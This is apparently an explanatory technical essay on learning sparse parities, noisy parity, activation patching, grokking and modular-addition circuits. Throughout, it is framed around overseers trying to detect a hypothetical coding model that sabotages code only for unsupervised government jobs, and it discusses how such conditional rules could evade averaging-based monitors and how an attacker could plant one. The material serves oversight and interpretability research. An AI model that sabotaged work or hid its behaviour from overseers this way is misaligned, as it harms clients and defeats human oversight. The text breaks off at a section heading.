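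Gaussian elimination does the same for any number of unknowns. With 1,000 features, 1,010 random jobs determine the solution with about 99.9 percent probability, and solving the equations takes on the order of a billion single-bit operations. The amount of computation does not depend on how many features the parity involves, so finding a parity of 500 features, which is infeasible with statistical queries, takes no more work than finding a parity of three.

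Fewer examples are enough when the parity is known to involve only a few features. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* gives a polynomial-time method that needs about $n^{1-1/k} \log n$ examples to learn a parity of $k$ out of $n$ features. The method repeatedly picks a random subset of $n^{1-1/k}$ features and solves for the parity using only those. For three relevant features out of 1,000, the subset has 100 features and contains all three relevant ones about once in 1,000 attempts, so a few thousand attempts will very likely succeed.

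### Noisy parity

Elimination needs every equation to be right, because it adds equations together and errors accumulate in the sums. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, the sum of 500 equations is correct almost exactly half the time. At this error rate, an overseer with 1,000 features could still draw fresh sets of 1,000 jobs until one set contained no errors, which would take about 23,000 sets on average. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, the expected number of sets has 46 digits. Real sabotage labels come from human or model judges, who can easily be wrong that often, and the feature readings also contain errors.

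Finding a parity from examples with random label errors is the *learning parity with noise* problem. Researchers usually assume that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) uses this assumption to prove that another problem is hard, and several cryptographic schemes rely on versions of it. For sparse parities, Barak and colleagues report that a learner is believed to need $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps even when the noise is very low, where $k$ is the number of features in the parity.

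The best general algorithm, which Blum, Kalai and Wasserman give in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, which is faster than brute force but far from polynomial. It adds together examples that agree on a whole block of bits, which cancels the block in one step. It reaches an equation for a single unknown after adding only about $\sqrt{n}$ examples, so some signal survives the noise. They also used it to show that statistical queries cannot learn everything that is learnable despite label noise, a question Kearns's theorem had left open. Parities on the first $\log n \log\log n$ of the $n$ bits are learnable from noisy examples in polynomial time, but not from a polynomial number of statistical queries with reasonable tolerance.

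Judges do not make mistakes at random, and a judge might consistently mislabel one kind of job. For uniformly random inputs, known methods reduce parity learning with adversarial label errors, which include consistent ones like these, to parity learning with random errors. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) combines that reduction with the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman to get a subexponential method for adversarial errors as well.

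### Whether the results of late 2026 change this

AI systems overturned several hardness assumptions in the fall of 2026, so a belief about noisy parity from 2020 needs checking. The statistical query bound still holds, because it is a theorem about how much one can learn from an average and does not assume that any computation is hard.

The most important conjecture to be refuted was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3SAT, the problem of satisfying many small logical constraints on $n$ variables at once, takes time exponential in $n$. In October, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it by solving 3SAT in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, 2026). Even if noisy parity could be solved in the same time, that would be slower than the $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's existing algorithm,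 at least for a learner with as many examples as their algorithm uses. For a parity of $k$ features, with $k$ small, testing all $n^k$ sets is much faster than either. The 3SAT result is also far from practical. According to *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026), the running time that one of OpenAI's proofs guarantees beats brute force only on inputs whose size is a number with hundreds of millions of digits.

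Lattice cryptography is more closely related to noisy parity. One of its central problems, learning with errors, also involves solving linear equations that contain small errors, but modulo a number larger than 2. Anthropic's results of November 2026 include a much faster quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm exploits a special algebraic structure and helps only when that structure is extremely large. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on either kind of lattice. Standard noisy parity uses random equations without this structure, so the quantum attack probably does not carry over, though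 neither source discusses this.

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found further cryptographic weaknesses, but they did not name the affected algorithms (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where*), so the disclosure is impossible to assess. Nothing else published in late 2026 gives a reason to think noisy parity has become easy.

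### Flipping one feature at a time

This difficulty disappears if the overseer can change the features and rerun the model. Flipping a feature changes the answer exactly when that feature belongs to the parity. The overseer therefore runs the model once on any starting input, then once more for each feature with only that feature flipped. For 1,000 features this takes 1,001 runs, however many features the parity involves.

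The bound does not apply to flipping a feature, because a flip compares the outputs on two inputs the overseer chose and does not average over data. Learning theorists call asking for the output on a chosen input a membership query. Flipping several features together can take even fewer runs, since the answer changes exactly when the group contains an odd number of relevant features. If three of 1,000 features are relevant, flipping all 1,000 changes the answer, so exactly one half of the list must contain an odd number of relevant features. Repeatedly testing one half and keeping whichever half has an odd number isolates one relevant feature after about ten more runs.

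Noise is much less of a problem here than it is for elimination. If the model's behavior departs from the rule at random in 10 percent of runs, the overseer can repeat each run 25 times and take the majority. This takes 25,025 runs in all, and the chance that any majority is wrong is well under 1 in 1,000.

Single flips work so well because flipping any relevant feature changes a parity, whatever the starting point, which isn't true of other rules. Suppose the coding model sabotaged only jobs that were both governmental and unsupervised. No single flip from a supervised private job would then trigger sabotage. Averages would find this rule easily, because each feature alone raises the odds of sabotage. An overseer who doesn't know the form of the rule therefore has reason to try both methods.

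In practice, the simplest way to flip a feature is to edit the prompt, such as by changing the client from a ministry to a private company. But one edit may flip two relevant features at once. If the model also infers from the new client that someone will review the code, both conditions for sabotage change and the parity stays the same. The model continues to sabotage the code, and the overseer wrongly concludes that the client makes no difference.

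### How well activation patching can imitate a flip

*Activation patching* makes the change inside the model instead, by overwriting part of an activation with its value from another input. In principle, this can flip a feature without changing the rest of the prompt. Experiments are needed to tell how close it comes to this in language models, but small examples show how it can go wrong.

One problem is that features can overlap. In the earlier example, a cat in the text adds $(1, 0)$ to the activation and happiness adds $(0.6, 0.8)$. A text with both has the activation $(1.6, 0.8)$, and removing the cat cleanly would leave $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the overseer instead overwrites the component along the cat direction with its value from a neutral text, which is 0, the result is $(0, 0.8)$. The fitted detector $(1, -0.75)$ then gives the text a score of −0.6 for "cat". No ordinary text in this example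 produces such a score, and we don't know how the later layers will respond to it. If the replacement value came from a happy text without a cat, the patch would be exact. So a clean patch, like a clean prompt edit, needs a pair of inputs that differ in only one feature.

The size of the change also matters. In the three-bit network from the previous section, the output depends on the number $s$ of bits that are on, and it is 1 for $s = 1$ and $s = 3$. Turning on a second bit at its normal strength moves $s$ from 1 to 2 and the output from 1 to 0. Turning it on at double strength moves $s$ to 3, and the output is 1 again. An overseer who steers too hard would therefore see no change and wrongly rule out a relevant feature. At half strength the output is 0.5, which is ambiguous. Trying a range of strengths guards against both problems.

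Patching too late can also hide a relevant feature. If the model combined the features at an earlier layer, changing one of them afterward has no effect. Changing a feature also has no effect if attention has already copied it to another position and the model uses the copy. Finding no effect at one layer and position is therefore weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

An effect is better evidence, but a patch can also change the output by disrupting the model. Parity allows an unusually good check for this. If features $i$ and $j$ both belong to the parity, patching either one alone changes the answer and patching both restores it, a pattern that disruption would rarely produce.

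Patching every latent of a large dictionary would take millions of runs, but the overseer can start with the latents that are active when the model misbehaves. Suppose the parity is odd whenever the model misbehaves, so that at least one relevant latent is on in any such run. Only a small fraction of latents are active on any one input, so the overseer can switch them off one at a time, and clean patches will reveal at least one that matters. If the parity has only two features, the overseer can then split the data on that latent and find the other with an ordinary average.

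### Rare features give a parity away

The lower bound assumes fair bits, and it weakens as the features become rarer. Suppose two independent features are each on for a share $p$ of inputs, and the label is their XOR. If $p$ is below one half, the best linear rule is "at least one is on", which is wrong only when both features are on. This happens for a share $p^2$ of inputs.

| Each feature is on | XOR is on | Correlation of one feature with XOR | Best linear accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "off" |
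|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 40% | 48% | 0.20 | 84% | 52% |
| 30% | 42% | 0.37 | 91% | 58% |
| 10% | 18% | 0.62 | 99% | 82% |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.70 | 99.99% | 98.02% |

If two independent features are each active on 1 percent of inputs, XOR and "at least one" disagree only when both are active, which is 0.01 percent of inputs. An overseer who ranks features one by one finds both features immediately.

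Longer parities need rarer features before single-feature averages expose them. If each of $k$ independent features has average sign $\mu = 1 - 2p$, the covariance between one relevant feature and the parity is $\mu^{k-1}(1 - \mu^2)$. With three features, the covariance reaches 0.01 when each is on 45 percent of the time. With ten, each must be on only about 18 percent of the time. Dependence between features can also expose a parity. For three fair features, each one's correlation with the parity equals the correlation between the other two, so if two tend to occur together, the third correlates with the parity. A parity of two fair features stays hidden from single-feature averages however strongly the two are related.

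The rarity of most sparse autoencoder latents makes the search much easier, but the linear rule's remaining errors all occur when latents are active together, and those cases may be the ones that matter. For example, a model might refuse requests that show either of two warning signs but comply when both are present. If each sign appears independently in 1 percent of requests, a linear rule based on the two signs predicts refusal with 99.99 percent accuracy and is wrong only when both are present. At a million requests a day, this happens about 100 times, and more often if users learn which combination works.

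The difficulty here is a shortage of examples. A random sample of 5,000 requests has about a 61 percent chance of containing no joint case, and without one, neither fitting nor testing can reveal the mistake. An auditor can fix this by building a test set in which all four combinations are equally common. But in that set each feature is present in half the requests, and neither correlates with refusal. The auditor therefore needs data at natural frequencies to find out which features matter, and balanced data to find out what happens when both are present.

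## How training finds sparse parities

Overseers need to worry about parities only if models learn them. Training adjusts a network's weights using averages over examples, so the statistical query bound implies that training also needs a lot of computation to find an unknown parity. Small networks still learn parities, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of relevant bits.

### Small networks trained from scratch

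Barak and colleagues ran the founding experiments in 2022, training small networks on random strings of $n$ bits, each labeled with the parity of the same $k$ bits. Nothing in the networks' design favored rules that depend on few bits. They were trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes at each step how the error on a small batch of examples would change with each weight (the gradient), then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Every batch was new, so a network could not succeed by memorizing.

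The main experiments covered $n$ = 10, 20 and 30, $k$ = 2, 3 and 4, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. The fifteen network designs included two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, single units with a zigzag or sine-wave response, and networks that multiply $k$ weighted sums together. The team made 25 attempts per setting. An attempt succeeded if the network classified 8,192 test strings without a mistake after at most 100,000 steps. In every setting, at least 20 percent of attempts succeeded with at least one of four learning rates (step sizes). That threshold is low, but random guessing would essentially never reach it. Small transformers were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16 and a different optimizer, Adam, which is standard for transformers.

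The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{\alpha k}$, where $\alpha$ is a small constant that depends on the design. The exponent increased on larger problems, so this rate does not hold indefinitely. Adding depth extended the range somewhat, and four-layer networks learned the parity of 7 out of 30 bits within 500,000 steps. Networks learned a parity of 3 out of 50 bits even when 49 percent of the labels were wrong, so they could not have been performing a hidden form of Gaussian elimination, which fails at far lower error rates.

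### How the gradient separates relevant bits from irrelevant ones

Small adjustments to individual weights can make progress towards learning a parity of fair bits, even though no single bit predicts the parity, because a nonlinear unit's gradient involves more than one bit at a time.

Take a single hidden unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)$ on bits written as signs, with every weight starting at 1. Suppose training pushes the unit's output to correlate with the label $y = \chi_S(x)$. The average push on weight $i$ is then

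$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}(x_1 + \dots + x_n > 0)\,\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. If bit $i$ is relevant, it appears twice in $y\,x_i$ and cancels, which leaves a parity of $k-1$ bits. If bit $i$ is irrelevant, $y\,x_i$ is a parity of $k+1$ bits. So the push on each weight measures how strongly the unit's on-off state correlates with a parity of either $k-1$ or $k+1$ bits.

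These correlations are *Fourier coefficients*, the coefficients $\hat g(T)$ from the previous section that express a function as a sum of parities. The on-off state here is a majority vote of the bits, which correlates more strongly with short parities than with somewhat longer ones. Training therefore pushes the weights on the relevant bits more strongly than the others. Barak and colleagues call this difference in correlation a *Fourier gap*.

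With five bits and the label $y = x_1x_2$, the majority vote has a correlation of $3/8$ with any single bit and $-1/8$ with any parity of three bits. The on-off state is half the majority vote plus a constant, so its correlations are half as large. The average push is therefore $+3/16$ on $w_1$ and $w_2$, and $-1/16$ on the other three weights. Gradient descent raises only the two relevant weights, although neither bit alone helps predict the label.

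For a parity of $k$ out of $n$ bits, the gap is on the order of $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so the number of examples needed to detect it grows as $n^{k-1}$. With 31 bits and a parity of four, for example, the pushes are about 0.0025 and 0.0003. Telling them apart reliably takes roughly a million examples, which bring the sampling error of the average down to about 0.0007. For odd $k$, this unit has no gap, because a majority vote is uncorrelated with every parity of an even number of bits. Adding a constant offset inside the unit restores the gap.

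SGD can find the relevant bits even when batches are too small to average the gradient accurately. Each step then moves the weights mostly at random, but the consistent movements add up in proportion to the number of steps, while the random ones grow only with its square root, so the relevant weights eventually stand out. Barak and colleagues proved that two-layer ReLU networks trained with SGD learn parities when $k$ is even, the initial weights are all $\pm 1$ and each batch has about $n^k$ examples, which is enough for one step to single out the relevant bits. Their experiments also worked with batches as small as a single example, which the proof does not cover.

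### Why the error stays flat for so long

Most of the networks showed no visible progress for most of their training, then improved suddenly. The networks that multiply weighted sums together explain this most simply. Suppose the bits come in three groups, each with one relevant bit, and the network multiplies one weighted sum per group. The average push on each relevant weight is then the product of the other two relevant weights, and irrelevant weights get no push on average. If all weights start at 1, each relevant weight $v$ follows

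$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2, \qquad v(t) = \frac{1}{1-t},$$

with time measured so that the weight becomes infinite at $t = 1$. The larger the relevant weights are, the faster they grow.

If each group has 10,000 irrelevant bits, together they typically add about $\pm 100$ to the group's sum, which hides the relevant bit's effect until that bit's weight is of similar size.

| Training time elapsed | Relevant weight | Error on new examples |
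|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 49.97% |
| 99% | 100 | 34% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | about 0% |

After 90 percent of training, the relevant weights have grown tenfold, but the network's predictions are still no better than chance.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that training finds the parity by random search, which would also produce a long plateau followed by sudden success. Random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any particular later one, yet in a million runs no network finished early. Runs that started from the same weights took similar times even when they saw different examples. Under random search, adding units should keep helping because a wider network would try more possibilities at once, but the benefit stopped well before the largest size tested, three million units.

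They also looked for quantities that change during the plateau, which they call *hidden progress measures*. The simplest is the largest change in any single weight since training began. It rose while the error was flat, and it rose differently when the labels were pure noise. The Fourier gap tended to widen during training, which their theory does not explain. In wide networks with polynomial units, the error fell steadily without a plateau.

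Someone watching a training run could compute the change in weights without knowing the parity. They could tell from it that the network was learning something, but not what it was learning.

### How close training comes to the lower bound

Barak and colleagues' proof for two-layer networks uses about $n^{k+1}$ examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to about $n^{k-1}$. For three relevant bits out of 1,000, the number of examples falls from a trillion to a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each example contributes to the gradient of every input weight, for a total of about $n^k$ queries, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

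The method uses only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores entries below a threshold, so all relevant weights grow at the same pace and most of the noise has no effect. However, the hidden units raise their input to the power $k$, so the designer has to know in advance how many bits matter.

The number of examples needed also depends on how varied the hidden units are. A network with about $k$ units can compute a parity of $k$ bits once those bits are known, but finding them takes more. Singh and colleagues measure variety by *effective width*, the number of independent directions needed to approximate the responses of all hidden units. A thousand near-copies of one unit have an effective width of about 1. They argue that, for $k$ relevant bits out of $n$, effective width times the number of fresh examples must be at least about $n^{k-1}$. For three relevant bits out of 1,000, an effective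 width of 10 would require on the order of 100,000 fresh examples, and a width of 100 about 10,000.

This trade-off assumes that information from successive batches adds up even though the network changes between them. Their experiments are consistent with the trade-off, but they tested only parities of three bits out of at most eleven. They also found that beyond a certain width, networks fitted their training examples faster but did not get new examples right any sooner.

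### Grokking on sparse parity

When training reuses a limited set of examples, a network can memorize them before it finds the rule. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 examples of a parity of 3 out of 40 bits. The networks soon classified every training example correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, accuracy on new examples jumped to 100 percent. Other researchers first reported this delayed jump, called *grokking*, on modular arithmetic.

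Merrill and colleagues tested which units mattered by removing those with the smallest incoming weights, as many as possible without changing any prediction. Before the jump, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterward, they depended on only 6 units in three of the five runs and 8 in the other two. The weights of these units started growing rapidly shortly before the jump, while those of the other units shrank. Merrill and colleagues conclude that two subnetworks compete, a dense one that fits the training examples and a sparse one that computes the parity.

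The memorizing subnetwork wins at first because it can start fitting immediately. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reduces the competition to

$$f = u\,v\,x_1 + w_1z_1 + \dots + w_dz_d,$$

where $x_1$ is the useful feature and the $z_i$ are irrelevant. The gradient for $u$ is proportional to $v$ and the other way around, so if both start small, their product grows slowly at first. The weights $w_i$ face no such delay and can fit accidents of the training data right away. This model starts with the useful feature already available, so it leaves out the search for the relevant bits. In the full problem, *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, helps the sparse solution win once the network has fitted its examples. Barak and colleagues found that more of it improves accuracy on new examples, but that too much prevents learning altogether.

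Judging by the counts of 6 and 8, the networks may compute the parity with units that each respond to particular combinations of the three bits. Eight units are enough to give each combination its own unit, and Merrill and colleagues found a variant with six. Four would suffice, but none of their runs found that solution. If the networks do work this way, "odd" is spread over several units, much as the sparse autoencoder in the earlier three-bit example split it between two latents, and someone looking at one unit at a time would not see a parity.

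Later experiments confirm the small subnetwork but show that training can avoid it. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, repeated the setup 20 times. On average, the plain networks fitted the training data by epoch 70 (an epoch is one pass through the data) and classified all new examples correctly by epoch 137. Networks with only 35 percent of their input connections active reached that accuracy by epoch 43. Regulating how often each unit was active as well brought this down to epoch 22, with about seven units computing the parity. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a modified learning rule spread a parity of 3 out of 20 bits over nearly all of the units. In networks trained on about 2,000 examples, a measure of how evenly the units share the computation rose from 0.15 to 0.96, while accuracy stayed at 100 percent. These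 runs generalized without a delay, so they are not evidence about grokking itself, but they show that an auditor cannot assume a learned parity occupies only a handful of units.

Progress before the jump is also measurable in the activations. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, projected last-layer activations onto random directions and measured how many directions were needed to keep the classes linearly separable. In networks trained on parity and two arithmetic-like tasks, this number fell gradually, and between 5 and 50 percent of its total drop on test data came before test accuracy began to rise. The measure requires sorting the activations by the correct label, so an overseer could use it as a warning only if they already suspected the right parity.

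### What makes parities easier to learn

All these costs are for fair, independent bits and a label that is a pure parity. Relaxing either condition can reduce them enormously.

Skewed inputs help because each relevant bit then correlates with the label on its own, as the previous section showed. For a parity of ten bits that are each on 10 percent of the time, the covariance is about 0.05, and ten thousand examples are more than enough to detect it. After finding the ten bits, the network only has to learn how to combine them. Kou and colleagues cite a related result that gradient descent needs only about $n$ examples if the data mix sparse and dense inputs and training follows a suitable curriculum.

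Simpler terms in the target help in a similar way. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four relevant bits:

$$z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 .$$

The first function is a pure parity, and training has to find all four bits at once. The second is a *staircase*. Training picks up $z_1$ easily because $z_1$ correlates with the target. Once some units depend strongly on $z_1$, the term $z_1z_2$ gives them a clear gradient toward $z_2$, and the same process adds each remaining bit up to the full product.

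Their *leap complexity* measures the largest step on such a staircase. It is the largest number of new bits that any one term of the function adds, with the terms ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the staircase above and 4 for the pure parity. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a function with leap $L$ takes about $n^{L-1}$ training steps to learn, or about $n$ if the leap is 1. With 1,000 bits, that is about a thousand steps for the staircase and a billion for the parity. The conjecture allows for rare exceptions, and they prove a version of it for certain functions of normally distributed inputs rather than bits.

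They also trained a network with 300 hidden units on 100 bits, with a target made up of $z_1$ and the parities of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The largest leap is 5. The network learned the terms one after another, with a plateau before each, and eventually learned the parity of 14 bits. By the same rule, learning that parity without the other terms in the target would take about $100^{13} = 10^{26}$ steps. A parity's length is therefore a poor guide to whether training can find it.

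Showing the network intermediate results turns one long parity into many short ones. Suppose the training text for a ten-bit parity gives the running parity after each bit. Each new result is the XOR of the previous result and one more bit. If the ten relevant bits are hidden among 1,000, a learner without the intermediate results has to search about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible sets of ten, while a learner with them has to search only about 500,000 possible pairs at each of the nine steps. If the learner is also given that each step uses the previous result, only about 1,000 candidates remain per step.

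Reasoning models write such steps in their *chain of thought*, the text they produce before answering. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model that has one wrong bit in its set scores no better than one that guesses at random, so it gets no credit for being close. Training on text that includes the steps, or rewarding individual steps, removes this difficulty. It also makes the parity easier to monitor as long as the model keeps writing the steps down, since each running result then appears in the text.

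### Whether a language model would learn one by accident

None of these experiments involved training a language model on ordinary text, and Barak and colleagues leave open whether real tasks contain parity-like subproblems. The best available argument extrapolates from the number of examples needed to learn a pure parity, about $n^{k-1}$, where $n$ now stands for the number of features the model might combine.

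| Features in the parity ($k$) | 30 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 1 million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 1,000 | $10^6$ |
| 3 | 900 | $10^6$ | $10^{12}$ |
| 4 | 27,000 | $10^9$ | $10^{18}$ |
| 7 | 730 million | $10^{18}$ | $10^{36}$ |

Suppose a model trains on ten trillion tokens, and one in a million is relevant to the behavior in question. With a million candidate features, those ten million relevant tokens are enough to learn an XOR of two features but far too few to learn a parity of three. Even if every token were relevant, there would be too few to learn a parity of four. So training is unlikely to produce a pure parity of many fair, unrelated features by accident.

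The table leaves out constants, which can matter a great deal. Barak and colleagues' four-layer networks learned a parity of 7 out of 30 bits from at most 16 million examples, far fewer than the 730 million the table implies. The choice of optimizer adds uncertainty too. Kou and colleagues' sign-based method behaves much like Adam when steps are small, which suggests that Adam should do well on parities. But when Leon tried Adam on the grokking tasks, it generally did worse than SGD, and some networks didn't generalize in the time available. The conditions differ greatly, since Kou and colleagues use huge batches of new examples and Leon reused 1,000 examples in batches of 32.

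The number of candidates is the weakest part of the argument, because a language model starts each task with features it has already learned. Predicting ordinary text may have taught the coding model to represent whether its client is a government agency and whether anyone will review the code. If only 30 such features are prominent when it writes code, learning a parity of four of them would take tens of thousands of examples rather than $10^{18}$.

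Other tasks can also supply the lower steps of a staircase. Suppose the model learns to write more formal comments for government clients and more error checks for code that will run unsupervised. Both features then affect its weights for reasons unrelated to sabotage, and later training only has to combine them. An overseer who examined only the sabotage record would not see these lower steps, because they belong to other behaviors.

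The argument also doesn't cover parities that someone plants on purpose. An attacker who knows the relevant features can train the model on each intermediate step, or write the computation directly into the weights, which takes only about as many units as there are relevant features.

Skewed features and lower-order terms in the same behavior make an accidental parity easier both to learn and to find by averaging. An XOR of two fair features has no skew or lower-order terms for averaging to detect, and is still easy enough for training to learn. Testing every pair of features would find it, but that requires accurate readings of both features and a record of cases in which the model misbehaved.

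## What networks that learn modular addition compute

The XOR of two bits is their sum modulo 2. Addition modulo a larger number $p$ extends this to the integers 0 to $p-1$, and it is the best-understood case of a trained network computing a joint dependence. The network uses hundreds of neurons, but ten directions in one layer carry nearly all the information it uses to compute its output.

### The task and its first reports

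The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and has to output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. For $p = 113$, the inputs 100 and 50 give 37. For each answer, every value of $a$ pairs with exactly one value of $b$, so neither number alone helps predict the answer. If the raw input has one coordinate for each value of $a$ and each value of $b$, the average input is the same for every answer. By the theorem in the LEACE paper, a linear probe on this input cannot beat a constant guess.

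Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on this and similar tasks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then worked out what a grokked network computes. Their main network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons, trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs for $p = 113$. It soon fitted its training pairs, but began to answer new ones correctly only after about 10,000 epochs.

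### Adding angles instead of numbers

The algorithm has four steps.

1. The network looks up a learned vector for each number. For a few *frequencies* $k$, this vector contains $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and $k$ is how many times the numbers 0 to $p-1$ wind around it.
2. Call the two angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The attention heads and hidden neurons multiply the coordinates to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
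$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$
3. Each candidate answer $c$ has its own angle, $\gamma = w_k c$. The output weights combine the two results into the candidate's score,
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma .$$
This score equals $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$ and is largest when $c$ is the right answer.
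4. The network adds up these scores over its frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so adding angles needs no separate step to take the remainder. For $p = 2$ the only angles are 0 and 180 degrees. Their cosines are $+1$ and $-1$ and their sines are zero, so step 2 reduces to the product of signs that defines a parity.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 are linear, while step 2 needs a nonlinear function. In the transformer, two attention heads do part of the multiplication, since a head multiplies the vector it copies by a weight that itself depends on $a$ and $b$. Hidden neurons can multiply too, which is easiest to see in a unit that squares its input:

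$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)^2 = 1 + \cos w(a+b) + \cos w(a-b) + \tfrac12\cos 2wa + \tfrac12\cos 2wb .$$

The task requires only the first wave on the right, and the other three are by-products. Shifting the two input waves by different amounts shifts the by-products differently, so a weighted sum over several units can cancel them and keep the wave in $a+b$. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit formulas for weights that solve the task with such waves.

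### Why one frequency is not enough

Take $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, so that the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the two numbers sit at about 257 and 206 degrees. Their coordinates are $(-0.22, -0.97)$ and $(-0.90, -0.43)$, and the first identity gives

$$(-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) \approx -0.22,$$

which is the cosine of 103 degrees, the position of the number 2. The scores for all seven candidates are as follows.

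| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads its closest rivals by 0.38 with either frequency alone and by 1.60 with both, because the answers that score close to it at one frequency score much lower at the other. Using both frequencies helps even when the total multiplier is the same. The network gives the right answer a probability of 76 percent if it multiplies the frequency-1 scores by 5, and 96 percent if it multiplies each frequency's scores by 2.5.

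The problem is worse for larger $p$. At $p = 113$, a single frequency gives the highest-scoring wrong answers 0.998 and the right answer 1. At frequency 14, these wrong answers are 8 away from the right one. Nanda and colleagues point out that frequency 35 gives the same wrong answers −0.990. If the five frequencies that their network uses have equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

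### Ten directions carry the answer

The five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each has a cosine and a sine direction in the space of hidden-neuron activations, for ten directions in total. When Nanda and colleagues projected the activations onto these directions, a multiple of the cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$ accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variance in each projection. The sum is therefore present in this layer as ten linear features, although no linear probe could read it from the raw input.

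Interventions showed that the network uses the ten directions. Keeping only the part of the activations along them halved the already tiny loss on new pairs. Removing that part raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, learned the same algorithm with three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run.

A linear probe can therefore tell from this layer whether the answer is 37, but a broader property, such as whether the answer is even, can be much harder to read. Even and odd numbers alternate, so evenness depends mostly on frequency 56, which moves almost half a turn per step, and this network doesn't use that frequency. The ten directions determine the answer, and hence whether it is even, but their best weighted sum accounts for only about 1 percent of the variance in evenness. A probe on the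 whole layer might do better, since the neurons also contain by-products.

### The circuit forms before accuracy rises

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues looked for it earlier in training. They removed the five frequencies from the output and measured how much worse the network did on its training pairs. In a separate test, they kept only the waves in $a+b$ at those frequencies.

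For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorized, and removing the frequencies made little difference. From then until epoch 9,400, it relied on them more and more for pairs it had already memorized, while its loss on new pairs stayed high. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only between epoch 9,400 and about epoch 14,000, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the networks did not grok.

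These measures are hard to use as a warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that tries all 56 frequencies and keeps the largest effect, which removes the need to know the five in advance but still requires knowing that frequencies matter.

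The training loss can be almost uninformative during this period. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using a modified update rule. Over a preselected window of 7,500 updates, the training loss varied by less than 8 percent in every run, while accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90 percent. The share of the hidden layer's variation that depends only on $a+b$ rose from about 2 to 12 percent.

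Twelve percent is low for a network that gets most answers right, but even an ideal network may fall well short of 100 percent. For networks of squaring units, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan put the share at 40 percent in the solution that separates right from wrong answers by the widest margin. This is because, as in the squared sum above, the wave in $a+b$ contributes only 0.5 of the total variance of 1.25, and the by-products contribute the rest.

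### How many neurons and frequencies take part

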